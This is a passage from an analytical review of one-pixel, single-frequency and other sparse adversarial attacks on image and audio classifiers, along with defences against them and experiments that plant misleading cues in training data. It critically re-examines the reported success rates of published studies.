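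Stacking such layers multiplies the gains. After three layers with this filter, the alternating wave has grown by a factor of 4³ = 64 and the slower one by 2³ = 8. A change to a single position is an equal mixture of all the waves, some of which grow a lot and others hardly at all, so its L2 size grows by a factor of about 30. No input's L2 size can grow by a larger factor than that of the wave with the largest gain.

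Tsuzuku and Sato proved the corresponding result for two-dimensional images with several channels. The input direction that a stack of convolutions amplifies most can always be a single wave, with its own strength in each colour channel. This still holds with normalisation layers and skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. With average pooling or filters that skip positions, the most amplified direction is a combination of a few waves. But the proof leaves out the nonlinear steps between layers, without which a deep network would be no more powerful than a linear model. The proof gives a good reason to try single waves, but only an experiment could show whether they fool real networks.

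The researchers tried each frequency on a batch of pictures and chose the one that changed the most predictions, which requires only the predicted labels. They report the fool ratio, the share of all test pictures whose predicted class changes, including pictures the network had already misclassified. On CIFAR-10, with no colour value changed by more than 10 out of 255, one fixed wave per network produced fool ratios of 50.7 to 82.3% on four convolutional networks. Random noise within the same limit produced 5.0 to 8.1%. On ImageNet, a single wave shared by four networks produced 34.6 to 49.7% at a limit of 10, and 62.3 to 76.3% at a limit of 20.

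The attack worked less well on handwritten digits. Even at a limit of 30, it had practically no effect on three of the four networks, though it changed 90.2% of the fourth network's predictions. Fully connected networks, which have no sliding filters, mostly lacked the sharply sensitive frequencies that convolutional networks had. Since the networks trained on the same pictures, this supports the explanation that the sensitivity comes from the architecture.

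### Comparing pixels with waves

Tsuzuku and Sato also tested single pixels and report a fool ratio of almost 0% in every setting. They added 255 to one pixel at a fixed position, which turned it white, and made the same change to a whole batch of pictures. Su and colleagues instead searched for a new position and colour for every picture, so the two findings do not conflict. Together, the results imply that many pictures have some harmful pixel of their own, but that no one position is harmful across many pictures when it turns white. Vargas and Su's low success rate at random positions fits with this.

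The pixel change and the stripes can have broadly similar L2 sizes, so a small overall change does not explain why the pixel test failed. On a 32 by 32 colour picture, stripes with a height of 10 have an L2 size of about 390. Turning a black pixel white has an L2 size of about 440, or less if the pixel was already bright. The two changes differ greatly in L-infinity size. Convolutional networks are much more sensitive to the stripes, as expected from the argument about gains.

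Sensitivity to one frequency, like sensitivity to one pixel, does not show that the classifier uses that feature as evidence, because a network may amplify a pattern that is weak or absent in ordinary pictures.

The gain argument also suggests a defence: keeping the gains small during training. Limiting each layer's largest gain directly takes a lot of computation, so Kanai, Ida and colleagues (2019), in *Absum*, instead penalised the absolute value of the sum of each filter's weights. That sum is the filter's response to a uniform input of ones. Their penalty allows large positive and negative weights as long as they roughly cancel, so it interferes less with learning than penalties on every weight. On five small-image datasets, it protected against the single Fourier attack better than standard penalties did, and it took about a tenth of the computing time of the direct limit.

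### Faster attacks with a few more pixels

Research on sparse attacks has mostly moved from changing one pixel to changing a few. In *SparseFool*, Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) extended the one-pixel search by allowing more pixels until it succeeded. On 100 sampled CIFAR-10 pictures, the extended search fooled the networks every time, typically with about two pixels, but took 103 to 167 seconds per picture.

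Their own method, SparseFool, uses the network's gradients. Near a picture, the boundary between two classes is often almost flat, so the program treats it as flat. It changes the pixel value that moves the picture towards the boundary fastest. If that value reaches the limit of its valid range before the picture crosses the boundary, the program moves on to the next value. SparseFool needed about 11 to 13 pixels on CIFAR-10 but took less than a second. On ImageNet it fooled four networks on every picture by changing a median of 0.14 to 0.29% of the pixels, or roughly 70 to 145 in a 224-by-224 picture. Random changes of similar extent fooled the networks on only 10 to 18% of pictures.

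Modas and colleagues noticed that the altered pixels often lay around an animal's head, and that when a label changed to "deer", the changes sometimes resembled antlers. This hints that sparse attacks partly exploit features the classifier uses. However, they did not run a removal test, and on ImageNet they found no features, such as eyes or ears, that the attack consistently targeted.

Attackers can now do nearly as well without access to gradients. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses a substitute model to rank pixels by likely importance, then tries eight extreme colour changes on them, one pixel at a time. It keeps the best change if that narrows the correct class's lead over its closest rival. With no limit on the size of each change, GreedyPixel fooled a CIFAR-10 network on all 1,000 test pictures with an average of 318 queries, and an ImageNet ResNet on 99.9% with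 980 queries. At eight queries per pixel, the search visited about 40 pixels per CIFAR-10 picture and about 120 per ImageNet picture.

### Defences against sparse attacks

A defence can repair or reject an altered picture before the network classifies it. This is easier when the change is a single bright dot, which stands out from its surroundings, than when it is spread over the whole picture. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that replaces suspicious patches and succeeds in 98.6% of cases, but may alter genuine detail. Another method flags altered medical images but also raises false alarms. Su and colleagues caution that attackers have evaded many detection methods by slightly modifying the original attack.

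The alternative is adversarial training, and its results depend heavily on the kind of perturbation used. Modas and colleagues found that L-infinity training raised the number of pixels SparseFool had to change on CIFAR-10 only from about 13 to 25. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, developed a sparse attack fast enough to run at every training step. It scores each pixel, changes only the highest-scoring ones, and uses gradients to adjust both the scores and the colours. To test the resulting networks, they combined this attack with a random search and counted an image as safe only if every attack failed.

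An ordinary network classified 93.9% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but none when an attacker could change 20 pixels. Under the same attack, networks trained on L-infinity attacks classified 5.3 to 6.7% correctly. The best network trained on sparse attacks classified 61.7% of attacked pictures correctly, and 89.8% of unaltered ones. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where the attacker could change 200 pixels, training on sparse attacks raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 61.2%.

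These figures overstate the networks' robustness. Zhong and Liu also attacked the same networks with small square patches. Two patches of 3 by 3 pixels cover at most 18 pixels, yet they reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 46.7%. Two patches of 10 by 10 cover at most 200 pixels and reduced the ImageNet network's accuracy to 10.0%. Every one of these patch attacks was also within the 20-pixel or 200-pixel limit of the unrestricted search, so that search must have missed many harmful changes. Zhong and Liu instead treat the result as a weakness against a type of change that was absent from the networks' training.

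Earlier training against sparse attacks had failed in a similar way. Two networks trained on an older attack kept 56.0% and 61.1% accuracy against that attack, but only 2.4% and 4.5% against Zhong and Liu's combination. A network can therefore be robust to one search procedure without being robust to sparse changes in general.

### Vision transformers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from convolutional networks, although many newer image systems use vision transformers. Instead of sliding small filters across a picture, vision transformers divide it into patches and combine information across all of them. So Vargas and Su's receptive-field explanation and the argument about stacked convolutions do not apply directly to them.

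Morshed and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of one-pixel and similarly sparse attacks, from a literature search that ended in February 2026. Almost none of the studies measured the attack on vision transformers in a standardised way, and the reviewers warn against concluding from this that transformers are either safer or more vulnerable. Wang and colleagues used GreedyPixel on a vision transformer and report high success rates, which shows that transformers are not immune to attacks that work pixel by pixel. But GreedyPixel can alter as many pixels as its query budget allows, so those rates do not show how often one pixel would be enough.

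## Search experiments on audio: changing one sample or one frequency

A recording is both a list of samples and a sum of pure waves, so an audio version of the one-pixel attack could change either one sample or one frequency. Researchers have tried both. Changing one frequency often changes the label a classifier gives to a music clip or a voice recording. Changing one sample almost never worked in one study and nearly always worked in another, but the studies set very different limits and counted successes differently.

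### How FreqReX ranks frequencies

Kelly and Chockler built FreqReX, the program behind their single-frequency results, to explain classifiers rather than to attack them. It removes some of a recording's Fourier coefficients, turns the rest back into sound, and checks whether the classifier still gives the same label. FreqReX needs access only to the classifier's outputs.

Kelly and Chockler call a set of frequencies sufficient if it produces the original label on its own and no smaller part of it does. A set is necessary if removing it from the recording changes the label. A complete set is both sufficient and necessary, and in the January experiments it also had to reproduce the classifier's original confidence to two decimal places.

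Suppose a clip has only five frequencies, a to e, and the classifier answers "blues" whenever a and b are both present or c and d are both present. Then {a, b} is sufficient but not necessary, because c and d still produce "blues" when a and b are removed. The set {a, c} is necessary, because removing it changes the label, but it is not sufficient, because a and c alone do not produce "blues". The sets {a, b, c} and {a, b, d} are each both sufficient and necessary. Kelly and Chockler expect real recordings to have several sufficient sets too, so finding one does not prove that the classifier used those frequencies and ignored the others.

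A music clip with 240,000 frequencies has 2^240,000 possible sets, far too many to test. FreqReX therefore estimates a responsibility score for each frequency,

1/|S|,

where S is the smallest group that produces the label and stops producing it when that frequency is left out. In the example, a belongs to the pair {a, b} and scores 1/2, while e contributes to no such group and scores 0. A frequency that could produce the label alone would score 1. The program estimates the scores by testing groups of frequencies, ranks the frequencies, and builds a sufficient set from the top of the ranking. The set it finds is small but may not be the smallest.

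To attack a clip, the program shifts the amplitudes of frequencies in the sufficient set and looks for the fewest shifts that change the label. It may alter up to 1,000 frequencies, about 0.4% of those in a music clip.

These frequencies are much closer together than musical notes. Audio sampled 16,000 times a second can represent frequencies up to 8,000 Hz, and dividing that range into 240,000 steps puts neighbouring frequencies a thirtieth of a hertz apart. More than 450 of them lie between middle C and the next key on a piano.

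### How much of the spectrum a classifier needs

Kelly and Chockler tested five genre classifiers on GTZAN, a popular collection of music clips that has known faults. They also tested three emotion classifiers on RAVDESS, a collection of recordings of 24 actors speaking in different emotional tones. All eight are public models made by fine-tuning general-purpose audio networks for the specific task. Those based on Wav2Vec2 and DistilHuBERT take the waveform as input, and those based on Whisper and AST take a spectrogram.

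On average across the ten genres, the classifiers needed between 7.7% and 10.2% of the frequencies to give the original label, but the share varied widely by genre. Wav2Vec2 needed 0.11% of the frequencies (about 260) for classical music and 27% for rock. Whisper needed 0.2% for classical and 41% for disco.

A tenth of the frequencies can hold much more than a tenth of the music, because most of a song's energy is in a small part of the spectrum. The very small sets need a different explanation, which may be that a model defaults to certain genres when the important frequencies are missing. When the researchers removed those frequencies from the clips, Wav2Vec2 and Whisper classified most of what remained as classical, and they had needed only 0.11% and 0.2% of the frequencies for classical clips. The two DistilHuBERT models labeled the remainder "hiphop" 409 and 280 times, and both had needed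 the fewest frequencies for hiphop clips.

These models probably have a default label for sound with most of its content missing. If Wav2Vec2 labels almost any nearly empty recording "classical", a classical clip will keep its label however much the program removes, and a tiny sufficient set reveals little about how the model recognises classical music. Kelly and Chockler's April study of transfer between models found that three fake-speech detectors similarly classified near-silence as real. Kelly and Chockler also acknowledge that every clip FreqReX alters is unlike the recordings the models were trained on.

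Kelly and Chockler next added together all the sufficient signals that a model had assigned to one genre. The classical mix contained 99 filtered clips, and three of the five models still classified it as classical, although people heard no particular genre in it. This is good evidence that the models assign a genre to sounds that aren't recognisably music of that genre. It is weaker evidence about how they classify normal clips, again because the models may have default labels.

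In April they used such a mixture as an attack, combining sufficient signals for "fake" and applying the result to genuine speech. On recordings from ASVspoof2019, a standard collection of real and synthetic speech, this changed the answer from real to fake 50% of the time on one detector and 53% on another, but never on the third. All three detectors had the same underlying architecture and training collection. Changing the answer from fake to real did not work on any of them.

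Agreement between genre classifiers on sufficient signals was about 26% overall and ranged from 20 to 29% depending on which model the signals came from. For complete signals, it ranged from 37 to 49%. Guessing among ten genres would give about 10%, so the models share some of their evidence. If they all relied on the same musical properties, agreement should have been much higher.

### Success rates for one frequency

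The abstract of the January study reports that changing one frequency out of 240,000 changes the classification 58% of the time. That figure is for the most easily changed of the five genre models, and the average for the five is 38%.

The one-frequency rate is even lower as a share of all attacked clips. Kelly and Chockler attacked clips that each model had classified correctly, and they report how often the attack succeeded within the budget of 1,000 frequencies and how often one frequency was enough. They describe the second number as a share of the successful attacks. The results for Wav2Vec2 on genre confirm this reading, since the attack succeeded on 55% of clips while the rate for five frequencies is 69%, which would be impossible if both were shares of all clips. Multiplying the success rate by the one-frequency rate gives the share of all attacked clips that one frequency could change.

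| Task | Model | Changed within the budget | One frequency enough, of those changed | One frequency enough, of all attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genre | DistilHuBERT 1 | 79% | 58% | 46% |
| | DistilHuBERT 2 | 78% | 48% | 37% |
| | Wav2Vec2 | 55% | 40% | 22% |
| | Whisper | 82% | 25% | 21% |
| | AST | 48% | 18% | 9% |
| Emotion | Wav2Vec2 | 99% | 79% | 78% |
| | DistilHuBERT | 75% | 35% | 26% |
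| | Whisper | 99% | 9% | 9% |

On this count, altering one frequency changed the label of 9 to 46% of the genre clips, averaging 27%, and 9 to 78% of the emotion recordings. The corrected rates still show that audio classifiers can fail because of one frequency, but they vary too much between models for a single percentage to describe audio classifiers in general.

Changing one frequency altered the waveform models' predictions more easily than the spectrogram models' on both tasks, although Wav2Vec2 and Whisper were nearly equal on genre. This fits how the models process sound. A typical spectrogram front end pools the spectrum into around a hundred bands, so a single narrow frequency is mixed with hundreds or thousands of others. Wav2Vec2 and DistilHuBERT instead begin with a stack of convolutions, and Tsuzuku and Sato showed for images that such stacks can amplify some waves far more than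 others. The experiments don't properly test this explanation, because the eight models also differ in size and training.

### Training clips, loudness and saved files

Many of the test clips were probably also training clips. The public genre models were trained on GTZAN, which has 100 classical clips. The mixture contained 99 correctly classified ones, so the experiment used nearly all of them. Kelly and Chockler list accuracies of 82 to 91% for genre models of this kind, so 99 correct answers out of 100 sugg
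ests that the models had memorized clips.

Testing on clips the network was trained on could bias the success rates in either direction. Classifiers are usually more confident about their training examples, which should make those classifications harder to change, so success rates might be higher on new clips. But a network that has memorised a clip may depend on details peculiar to it, and changing those details might be unusually effective.

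The size of the changes is another complication. The budget limits how many frequencies may change (an L0 limit), which does not by itself prevent one of them from becoming loud. Kelly and Chockler state that the change "can be so small that it is practically inaudible", but this does not show that successful attacks are typically that quiet. A useful control would be to shift randomly chosen frequencies by the same amounts, much as Su and colleagues tried random pixels and Tsuzuku and Sato tried random noise.

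Kelly and Chockler note that saving an altered clip often erases the change when the clip is stored as a wav file, which records each sample as a whole number. The usual format has 65,536 levels, so if the waveform runs from −1 to 1, neighbouring levels are about 0.00003 apart. The original samples sit exactly on these levels. If the added wave never exceeds half a step, or about 0.000015, rounding restores the original recording exactly.

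Common software lets an attacker avoid the rounding by sending the classifier the unrounded numbers directly, but an attacker who can only upload a recording can't do this. Rounding isn't a problem for the one-pixel attack on images, because it uses ordinary colour values that any picture file can store.

Kelly and Chockler also confined the changes to short frames of the recording, using only clips that the first attack had already changed. This worked on nearly all of them. In one case, a small alteration with a brief spike of noise about 1.6 seconds into the recording changed the label from "calm" to "sad". Between 91 and 100% of the successes used the shortest frames, which last 16 milliseconds. The program may have tried those first, so this does not show that short changes work better than long ones.

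### Changing one sample

The closest audio equivalent of the one-pixel attack changes one sample of the waveform. Chang, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *STAA-Net*, tested this on speech-emotion classifiers as a baseline for their own attack. They adjusted all recordings to 6.0 seconds in the Italian dataset DEMoS and 8.7 seconds in the English dataset IEMOCAP. At 16,000 samples a second, the attack had to choose one sample from 96,000 in DEMoS or 139,200 in IEMOCAP.

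The attack hardly ever worked. It changed no predictions by Emo18, a small network that the researchers trained from scratch. It changed between 0.00 and 0.19% of predictions by Wav2Vec2, depending on the collection and the set of recordings. The highest rate was two of 1,031 recordings.

However, this version of the attack was much more restricted than the original. Chang and colleagues wanted the changes to be hard to hear, so they allowed the sample to move by at most 0.05 on DEMoS and 0.01 on IEMOCAP. On a scale from −1 to 1, those caps are 2.5% and 0.5% of the full range, equivalent to changing a colour value in a picture by about 6 units or 1 unit out of 255. Su and colleagues set no cap, and their successful attacks on CIFAR-10 changed each colour value by more than 120 units on average. The audio search also stopped after 20 steps, while the image search ran for up to 100 rounds with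 400 candidates.

SparseFool, the gradient attack that needed only a dozen or so pixels on CIFAR-10, also worked poorly under the cap. Each sample reached its limit so soon that the attack had to change more of them, and it altered 95 to nearly 100% of the samples in DEMoS recordings. It still changed only 13% of Emo18's predictions and 48% of Wav2Vec2's on the test recordings.

Chang and colleagues' own method, STAA-Net, trains a second neural network to produce the perturbation. One part of the network sets how much to change each sample, another selects which samples to change, and the program multiplies their outputs. During training, a penalty on the number of selected samples keeps the perturbation sparse. On the DEMoS test recordings, STAA-Net changed 78.5% of Emo18's predictions by altering 6.25% of the audio samples, and 76.1% of Wav2Vec2's by altering 12.9%.

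Changing 6.25% of 96,000 samples is sparse compared with changing all of them, but it still means changing 6,000. The fraction is also exactly one in sixteen, which suggests that the network may have learned a regularly repeating pattern. Equal changes at every sixteenth sample would make a steady buzz at 1,000 Hz and its multiples. The perturbation would then be sparse in frequency too, and closer to a few of FreqReX's frequencies than to a few isolated clicks.

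### A one-sample attack without the cap

With a looser limit, changing one sample can be enough. In *Stealthy Attack Towards Speaker Recognition Based on One-“Audio Pixel” Perturbation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2021) attacked speaker verification, in which a system compares a recording with a registered voice and accepts it if the similarity is above a threshold. The attacker changes one sample in a recording of someone other than the victim so that the system accepts it as the victim's voice. The only limit on the altered sample is the largest value that the audio format can store.

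The search uses differential evolution, as in the one-pixel attack. Each candidate specifies a position in the recording and the amount to add there. A search starts with 140 candidates and runs for up to 1,000 rounds, but stops early if 100 rounds bring no improvement. The attack succeeded against all 60 registered speakers on one system, and against 98.3% and 95% of them on two others.

But these are percentages of victims, not recordings. For each victim, Shen and colleagues took the 50 recordings that the system already rated as most similar to the victim's voice, and counted the attack as successful if it worked on any of them. Some of the 50 may have needed no change at all. The main system had an equal error rate of 5%, so at that threshold it accepted about one in twenty recordings from the wrong person. Among 50 independent recordings, the chance that at least one gets through unaltered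 is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

This estimate is rough because recordings of the same person are not independent. The 98.5% accuracy that Shen and colleagues report at this threshold also implies fewer false acceptances. If the system accepted only 1.5% of wrong voices, the chance of at least one false acceptance in 50 recordings would be 53%. But the attackers picked the most similar recordings rather than 50 at random, which raises the chance again. Shen and colleagues give no success rate for the unaltered recordings, so it is unclear how much the changed sample contributed.

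Their other experiments suggest that the choice of recording mattered a great deal. With recordings from 30 people, changing one sample was enough for the attack to succeed against 91.7% of victims. Allowing it to change ten samples raised this to 96.8%, while adding recordings from ten more people raised it to 100% with only one sample changed. In 93% of the successful pairs, the attacker and victim were of the same sex. Changing one sample seems to be enough to push a similar voice over the threshold, but rarely enough to make a very different voice similar.

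The altered sample was sometimes audible. Ten volunteers listened to normal and attacked recordings and marked 38% of those with one altered sample as attacked, compared with 11% of the normal ones. They marked 71% of the recordings altered by an older attack that changes the whole recording. Shen and colleagues suggest removing isolated outliers before classification, or compressing the recording with a format such as MP3, which may discard the altered sample.

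The two studies differ in the task, the cap, the length of the search and how they count successes. They can't show how often one freely chosen sample would change an ordinary audio classifier's answer. Chang and colleagues' near-zero rates are evidence only about very small clicks, and Shen and colleagues' near-perfect rates apply to an attacker who can choose among many voices.

### Why one frequency is like a grating

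Changing one sample and changing one frequency both alter a single coordinate out of a very long list, but they differ enormously in how much of the recording they affect. The energy of a perturbation is the sum of its squared changes, which is the square of its L2 size. Moving one sample by c adds an energy of c². A steady tone of amplitude A over N samples adds

NA²/2,

because the square of a wave averages half the square of its peak.

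Changing one sample by 0.05, Chang and colleagues' larger cap, produces a click with an energy of 0.0025. A tone with an amplitude of 0.001, played throughout a 30-second clip of 480,000 samples, has an energy of 480,000 × 0.001²/2 = 0.24. The tone's peak is a fiftieth of the click's, but its energy is 96 times as large. The tone would therefore fit more easily under a limit on the largest change to any sample, and the click under a limit on total energy.

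The click and the tone also differ in the spectrogram that some classifiers use. Suppose each frame has 1,024 samples and no smoothing at its edges. A click of 0.05 adds at most 0.05 to the strength of every frequency in the frame that contains it. A tone of 0.001 that matches one of the frame's frequencies adds up to 0.001 × 1,024/2 ≈ 0.5 to that frequency in every frame of the clip. In the spectrogram, the click is a very faint column and the tone is a row about ten times as strong.

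Energy cannot explain all the results. A click that moves a sample by 1 has an energy of 1, about four times that of the tone, so an attacker with no limit on the size of the change can also put a lot of energy into one sample. The waves that disappear when a clip is saved as a wav file are much weaker than the tone in this example. A wave with an amplitude of 0.000015, just small enough to vanish, has an energy of about 0.00005 over 30 seconds, less than a fortieth of the 0.05 click's energy. If waves that faint do change a label, either the clip was already very close to the boundary between two classes or the network amplifies that frequency very strongly.

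Changing one audio sample is equivalent to changing one pixel in an image. Adding a tone is equivalent to adding the stripes of the single Fourier attack, since both change one Fourier coefficient and therefore nearly every number in the input.

| Input | Change | Coordinates to choose from | Input numbers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 picture | One pixel | 1,024 | 3 of 3,072 |
| CIFAR-10 picture | One set of stripes | About 500 | Nearly all 3,072 |
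| 30-second clip | One sample | 480,000 | 1 of 480,000 |
| 30-second clip | One frequency | About 240,000 | Nearly all 480,000 |

Kelly and Chockler compare their result to the one-pixel attack, which also changes a single coordinate. The single Fourier attack is a better comparison, because a single frequency in audio corresponds to faint stripes across a whole picture. The experiments still differ, since Tsuzuku and Sato chose one set of stripes for a whole collection of pictures, while FreqReX looks for a new frequency in every clip. A closer match would be a search for the most harmful stripes in each picture separately, or for one tone that changes the labels of many recordings.

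The comparison also depends on the length of the recording. A wave spread over N samples has the same energy as a change of size c to one sample when its amplitude is c√(2/N), which is about 0.044c for 1,024 samples and 0.002c for 480,000. Because the equivalent tone is fainter in a longer recording, a classifier with long inputs may be easier to attack with one inaudible frequency even if it is no more fragile per unit of energy.

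### Changing the gain of whole frequency bands

A single frequency a thirtieth of a hertz wide rarely changes by itself outside an experiment. Microphones and rooms make whole ranges of frequencies louder or quieter. *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, which Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues presented at a signal-processing conference in 2026, describes an attack that imitates this. The attack multiplies each frequency band of a spectrogram by a gain, a number that stays the same throughout the recording. The attacker controls only 128 numbers for one tested model, PaSST, and 64 for the other, CNN14.

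The attack begins with every gain at 1, which leaves the sound unchanged. At each step, the program calculates how a small increase in each cell of the spectrogram would affect the classifier's loss, adds up these effects along each band, and raises or lowers the band's gain by a fixed amount according to the sign of the total. Each gain must stay between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so with ε = 0.1 every band stays between 90% and 110% of its original strength.

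This attack can change all the gains at once, so it is not sparse. But it adjusts far fewer numbers than an attack that can alter every cell of the spectrogram, and it cannot add a click or change the rhythm. It still lowered accuracy substantially on all three collections that Dettmer and colleagues tested, which covered environmental sounds, spoken words and musical instruments. Accuracy dropped even at small values of ε, although the models had already trained on recordings with random volume changes and with parts of the spectrogram masked out.

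The attack did better than a random search over the same range of filters in every combination except CNN14 on musical instruments, where the difference was not statistically significant. At ε = 1 the attacker can erase the recording by setting every gain to zero, but neither search reliably found this filter, so neither was thorough.

One reason may be the formula used to choose which way to move each gain. Changing a gain has more effect in a loud frame than in a quiet one, so the exact calculation would weight each cell by its original strength. Dettmer and colleagues' formula omits this weight. A better search might therefore find more harmful filters, and the measured accuracies are upper limits on the models' robustness.

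Dettmer and colleagues then adversarially trained PaSST on filtered recordings. For each collection, they trained one model at each of ten values of ε from 0.1 to 1. The models resisted the filter attack much better on all three collections, even when the training used only small changes. They still lost accuracy when the attack used a larger ε than they had trained on. Training could take up to ten times as long, and the models that resisted the strongest filters did slightly worse on unaltered recordings.

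The same attack produced both the training filters and the test filters, so the measured robustness may not extend to other attacks. In Zhong and Liu's pixel experiments, networks that resisted one sparse attack failed badly against another. Dettmer and colleagues suggest using mathematical verification for guarantees that do not depend on a particular search. They also propose restricting the attack to filters that model specific microphones and rooms, because an arbitrary set of 128 gains may not correspond to any real device.

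## Controlled training: planting a misleading cue in images and sounds

Researchers can test which features a classifier relies on by planting a cue in its training data, as in the stars-and-moons experiment. They tie a chosen property to the label, train a classifier, and compare its accuracy on test data that keeps this link and test data that changes it. This is more direct than searching a trained classifier for a harmful pixel or frequency, which reveals little about what it uses on ordinary inputs.

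A planted cue is the same throughout the dataset, whereas an attack changes each input differently, often in a way that would never occur by chance. The experimenters specify the cue before training starts, and they can also train a second network on data without it. If the second network does well on the shifted test and the first does badly, the cue caused the difference. Because the experimenters put the cue there themselves, the design can't show whether any classifier in actual use has learned a similar one.

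A fall in accuracy on the shifted test does not prove that a classifier relies on the cue. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, distinguish two reasons why a fake-speech detector may fail on new recordings. One is domain shift, such as an unfamiliar telephone codec, which hurts almost any detector, including one that learned the right features. The other is a shortcut, which by their definition requires that the cue correlate with the label in the training data and that the detector's internal representation carry information about the cue even after accounting for the genuine traces of speech synthesis.

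Deleting a cue from the test data can both remove a hint and give the classifier inputs unlike any it trained on. Pairing the cue with the wrong class avoids the second problem, because each part of the input remains familiar and only the combination is new.

### Birds and digits on borrowed backgrounds

Waterbirds is the standard test of whether image classifiers rely on the background. It combines two kinds of bird with two backgrounds to make four groups, and researchers usually report accuracy on the worst group as well as the average. A classifier that used only the background would score 95% on images with the same mix of groups as the training set, but 0% on waterbirds over land and landbirds over water, while one that used only the bird would do about equally well in all four groups.

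The strength of the cue is fixed in Waterbirds. In the Delft University of Technology bachelor's thesis *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) built a test in which the cue can be made harder to learn. Each picture shows a handwritten digit as a black silhouette on a CIFAR-10 photograph. Every digit has its own set of N photographs, so a network could identify the digit from the background alone, but it would have to memorise 10 photographs when N is 1 and 640 when N is 64. The shifted test uses the same photographs but reassigns the sets among the digits.

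LeNet, a small convolutional network, scored 37.5% on the shifted test with four backgrounds per digit, 71.3% with eight, and over 91% with 32 or more. Its accuracy on the matched test was high throughout. With only one or two backgrounds per digit, it almost always predicted the digit paired with the background in training. The silhouettes were easy enough to classify, since a LeNet trained on them without backgrounds reached about 94%. The network evidently began using the digits when there were too many backgrounds to memorise easily, which fits the account of learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels.

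Larger networks kept using the backgrounds for longer. With eight backgrounds per digit, two Wide ResNets with three and six times as many weights as LeNet scored 13.0% and 26.6%. Hidayat excluded some Wide ResNet runs because they failed even on the matched test, so these figures are less certain than LeNet's. The loss function also affected accuracy. These networks were trained on squared error, and switching LeNet to cross-entropy reduced its accuracy with eight backgrounds by 33 points, to about 38%.

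Hidayat also tested LeNet on background photographs it had never seen. With four backgrounds per digit, it scored 45.7% on these and 37.5% on the reassigned ones. Familiar backgrounds that indicated the wrong digit lowered the score more than unfamiliar ones did, although the unfamiliar ones changed the inputs more.

### White patches and the design of the network

Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, compared three kinds of network on a much smaller cue. They put a white patch of 4 by 4 pixels on each training picture, at a position that depended on the class. The pictures came from CIFAR-10, where the patch covers 16 of the 1,024 pixels, and from three other collections: handwritten digits, house numbers and clothing. They then tested each network on pictures with and without the patches.

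Accuracy was nearly perfect with the patches and much lower without them on all four collections. The drop was largest for vision transformers, smaller for fully connected networks, and smallest for convolutional networks. Suhail and Sethi plot the accuracies but don't list them, so the ranking is easier to read from the plots than the size of the differences.

The ranking may depend on the cue being a position. A vision transformer normally adds a positional encoding to each image tile, a set of numbers that marks where the tile came from. Without this encoding, it treats the tiles as an unordered collection, and a white patch that fills one tile looks the same wherever it is. In a later version of the study, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) removed the encodings, and the transformers' drop shrank to nearly that of the convolutional networks. They write in their abstract that transformers without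 the encodings are especially prone to shortcuts, which contradicts these results. Convolutional networks also have more trouble using position. Hidayat's Wide ResNets are also convolutional, yet they relied heavily on backgrounds, so the design does not protect a network against cues in general.

Every training picture had a patch, so a picture without one was also unfamiliar to these networks. Moving the patch to another class's position would have separated the effect of this unfamiliarity from reliance on the patch, but neither version of the study includes that test.

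Longer training and higher learning rates, which make each training step larger, both increased the drop. In the linear model with two cues, longer training eventually helped because the stronger cue was wrong on 5% of the examples. The white patch was never wrong in the training data, so nothing in that data pushed the networks to stop using it.

### Everyday sounds over changing backgrounds

Sound suits this kind of experiment because two recordings can simply be added together. *SpurAudio* combines 38 foreground classes, such as coughing, chainsaws and pigs, with unrelated background sounds, four for each class. To set the level, the program measures the loudness of both recordings in decibels and multiplies the background by

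10^((L_fg − L_bg − 8)/20),

where L_fg and L_bg are the loudness of the foreground and the background. If the foreground is at −20 and the background at −14, the multiplier is 0.2 and the background ends up at −28. It is always 8 decibels below the foreground, at roughly 40% of its amplitude, which is typical of noisy everyday settings. Annotators checked that both sounds were audible and distinct, and kept 16,378 of 50,116 mixtures.

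The benchmark tests few-shot classification. A network first trains on one group of classes, then receives one or five labelled examples of each of five new classes and has to classify further recordings of them. The network turns each recording into a vector, and a small component called the head compares the vectors. The simplest head averages the vectors of each class's examples into a prototype and assigns each new recording to the class with the nearest prototype.

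In the matched test, the new recordings have the same backgrounds as the labelled examples of their class, but in the shifted test their backgrounds also occur with other classes. The misleading link between background and class is therefore in the handful of labelled examples, whose classes the network has not trained on.

With five examples per class, all the heads lost accuracy on the shifted test. The table shows the results for four of them on a small convolutional network and on CLAP, a large model trained on pairs of sounds and written descriptions.

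| Head | Small network, matched | Small network, shifted | CLAP, matched | CLAP, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest prototype | 71.9% | 61.2% | 95.3% | 87.0% |
| Linear classifier | 75.8% | 63.1% | 95.5% | 87.0% |
| Cosine classifier | 65.2% | 59.2% | 95.3% | 86.6% |
| Label propagation | 56.6% | 54.6% | 97.4% | 95.7% |

CLAP with the prototype head loses fewer points of accuracy than the small network, but its error rate nearly triples, from 4.7% to 13.0%. Its accuracy is high partly because it had already been trained on collections that cover the same kinds of sound.

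As a control, the researchers removed the background from the recordings to be classified but left it in the labelled examples. Accuracy was higher than with a misleading background but lower than with a matching one. A recording without a background should be easier to recognise, so the lower accuracy suggests that the matching backgrounds had been helping. Part of the drop could also be due to domain shift, because the clean recordings differ from the noisy labelled examples.

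On the small network, the prototype head lost 2.3 points with one example per class and 10.8 points with five. Averaging several examples removes their accidental differences and keeps what they share, which here can include the background. The losses also grew when the researchers made the backgrounds louder, so loudness may be a workable measure of availability for sound, as size was for images. But louder backgrounds also drown out the foreground, so an experiment on availability would have to separate the two effects.

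### Does vector length explain the losses?

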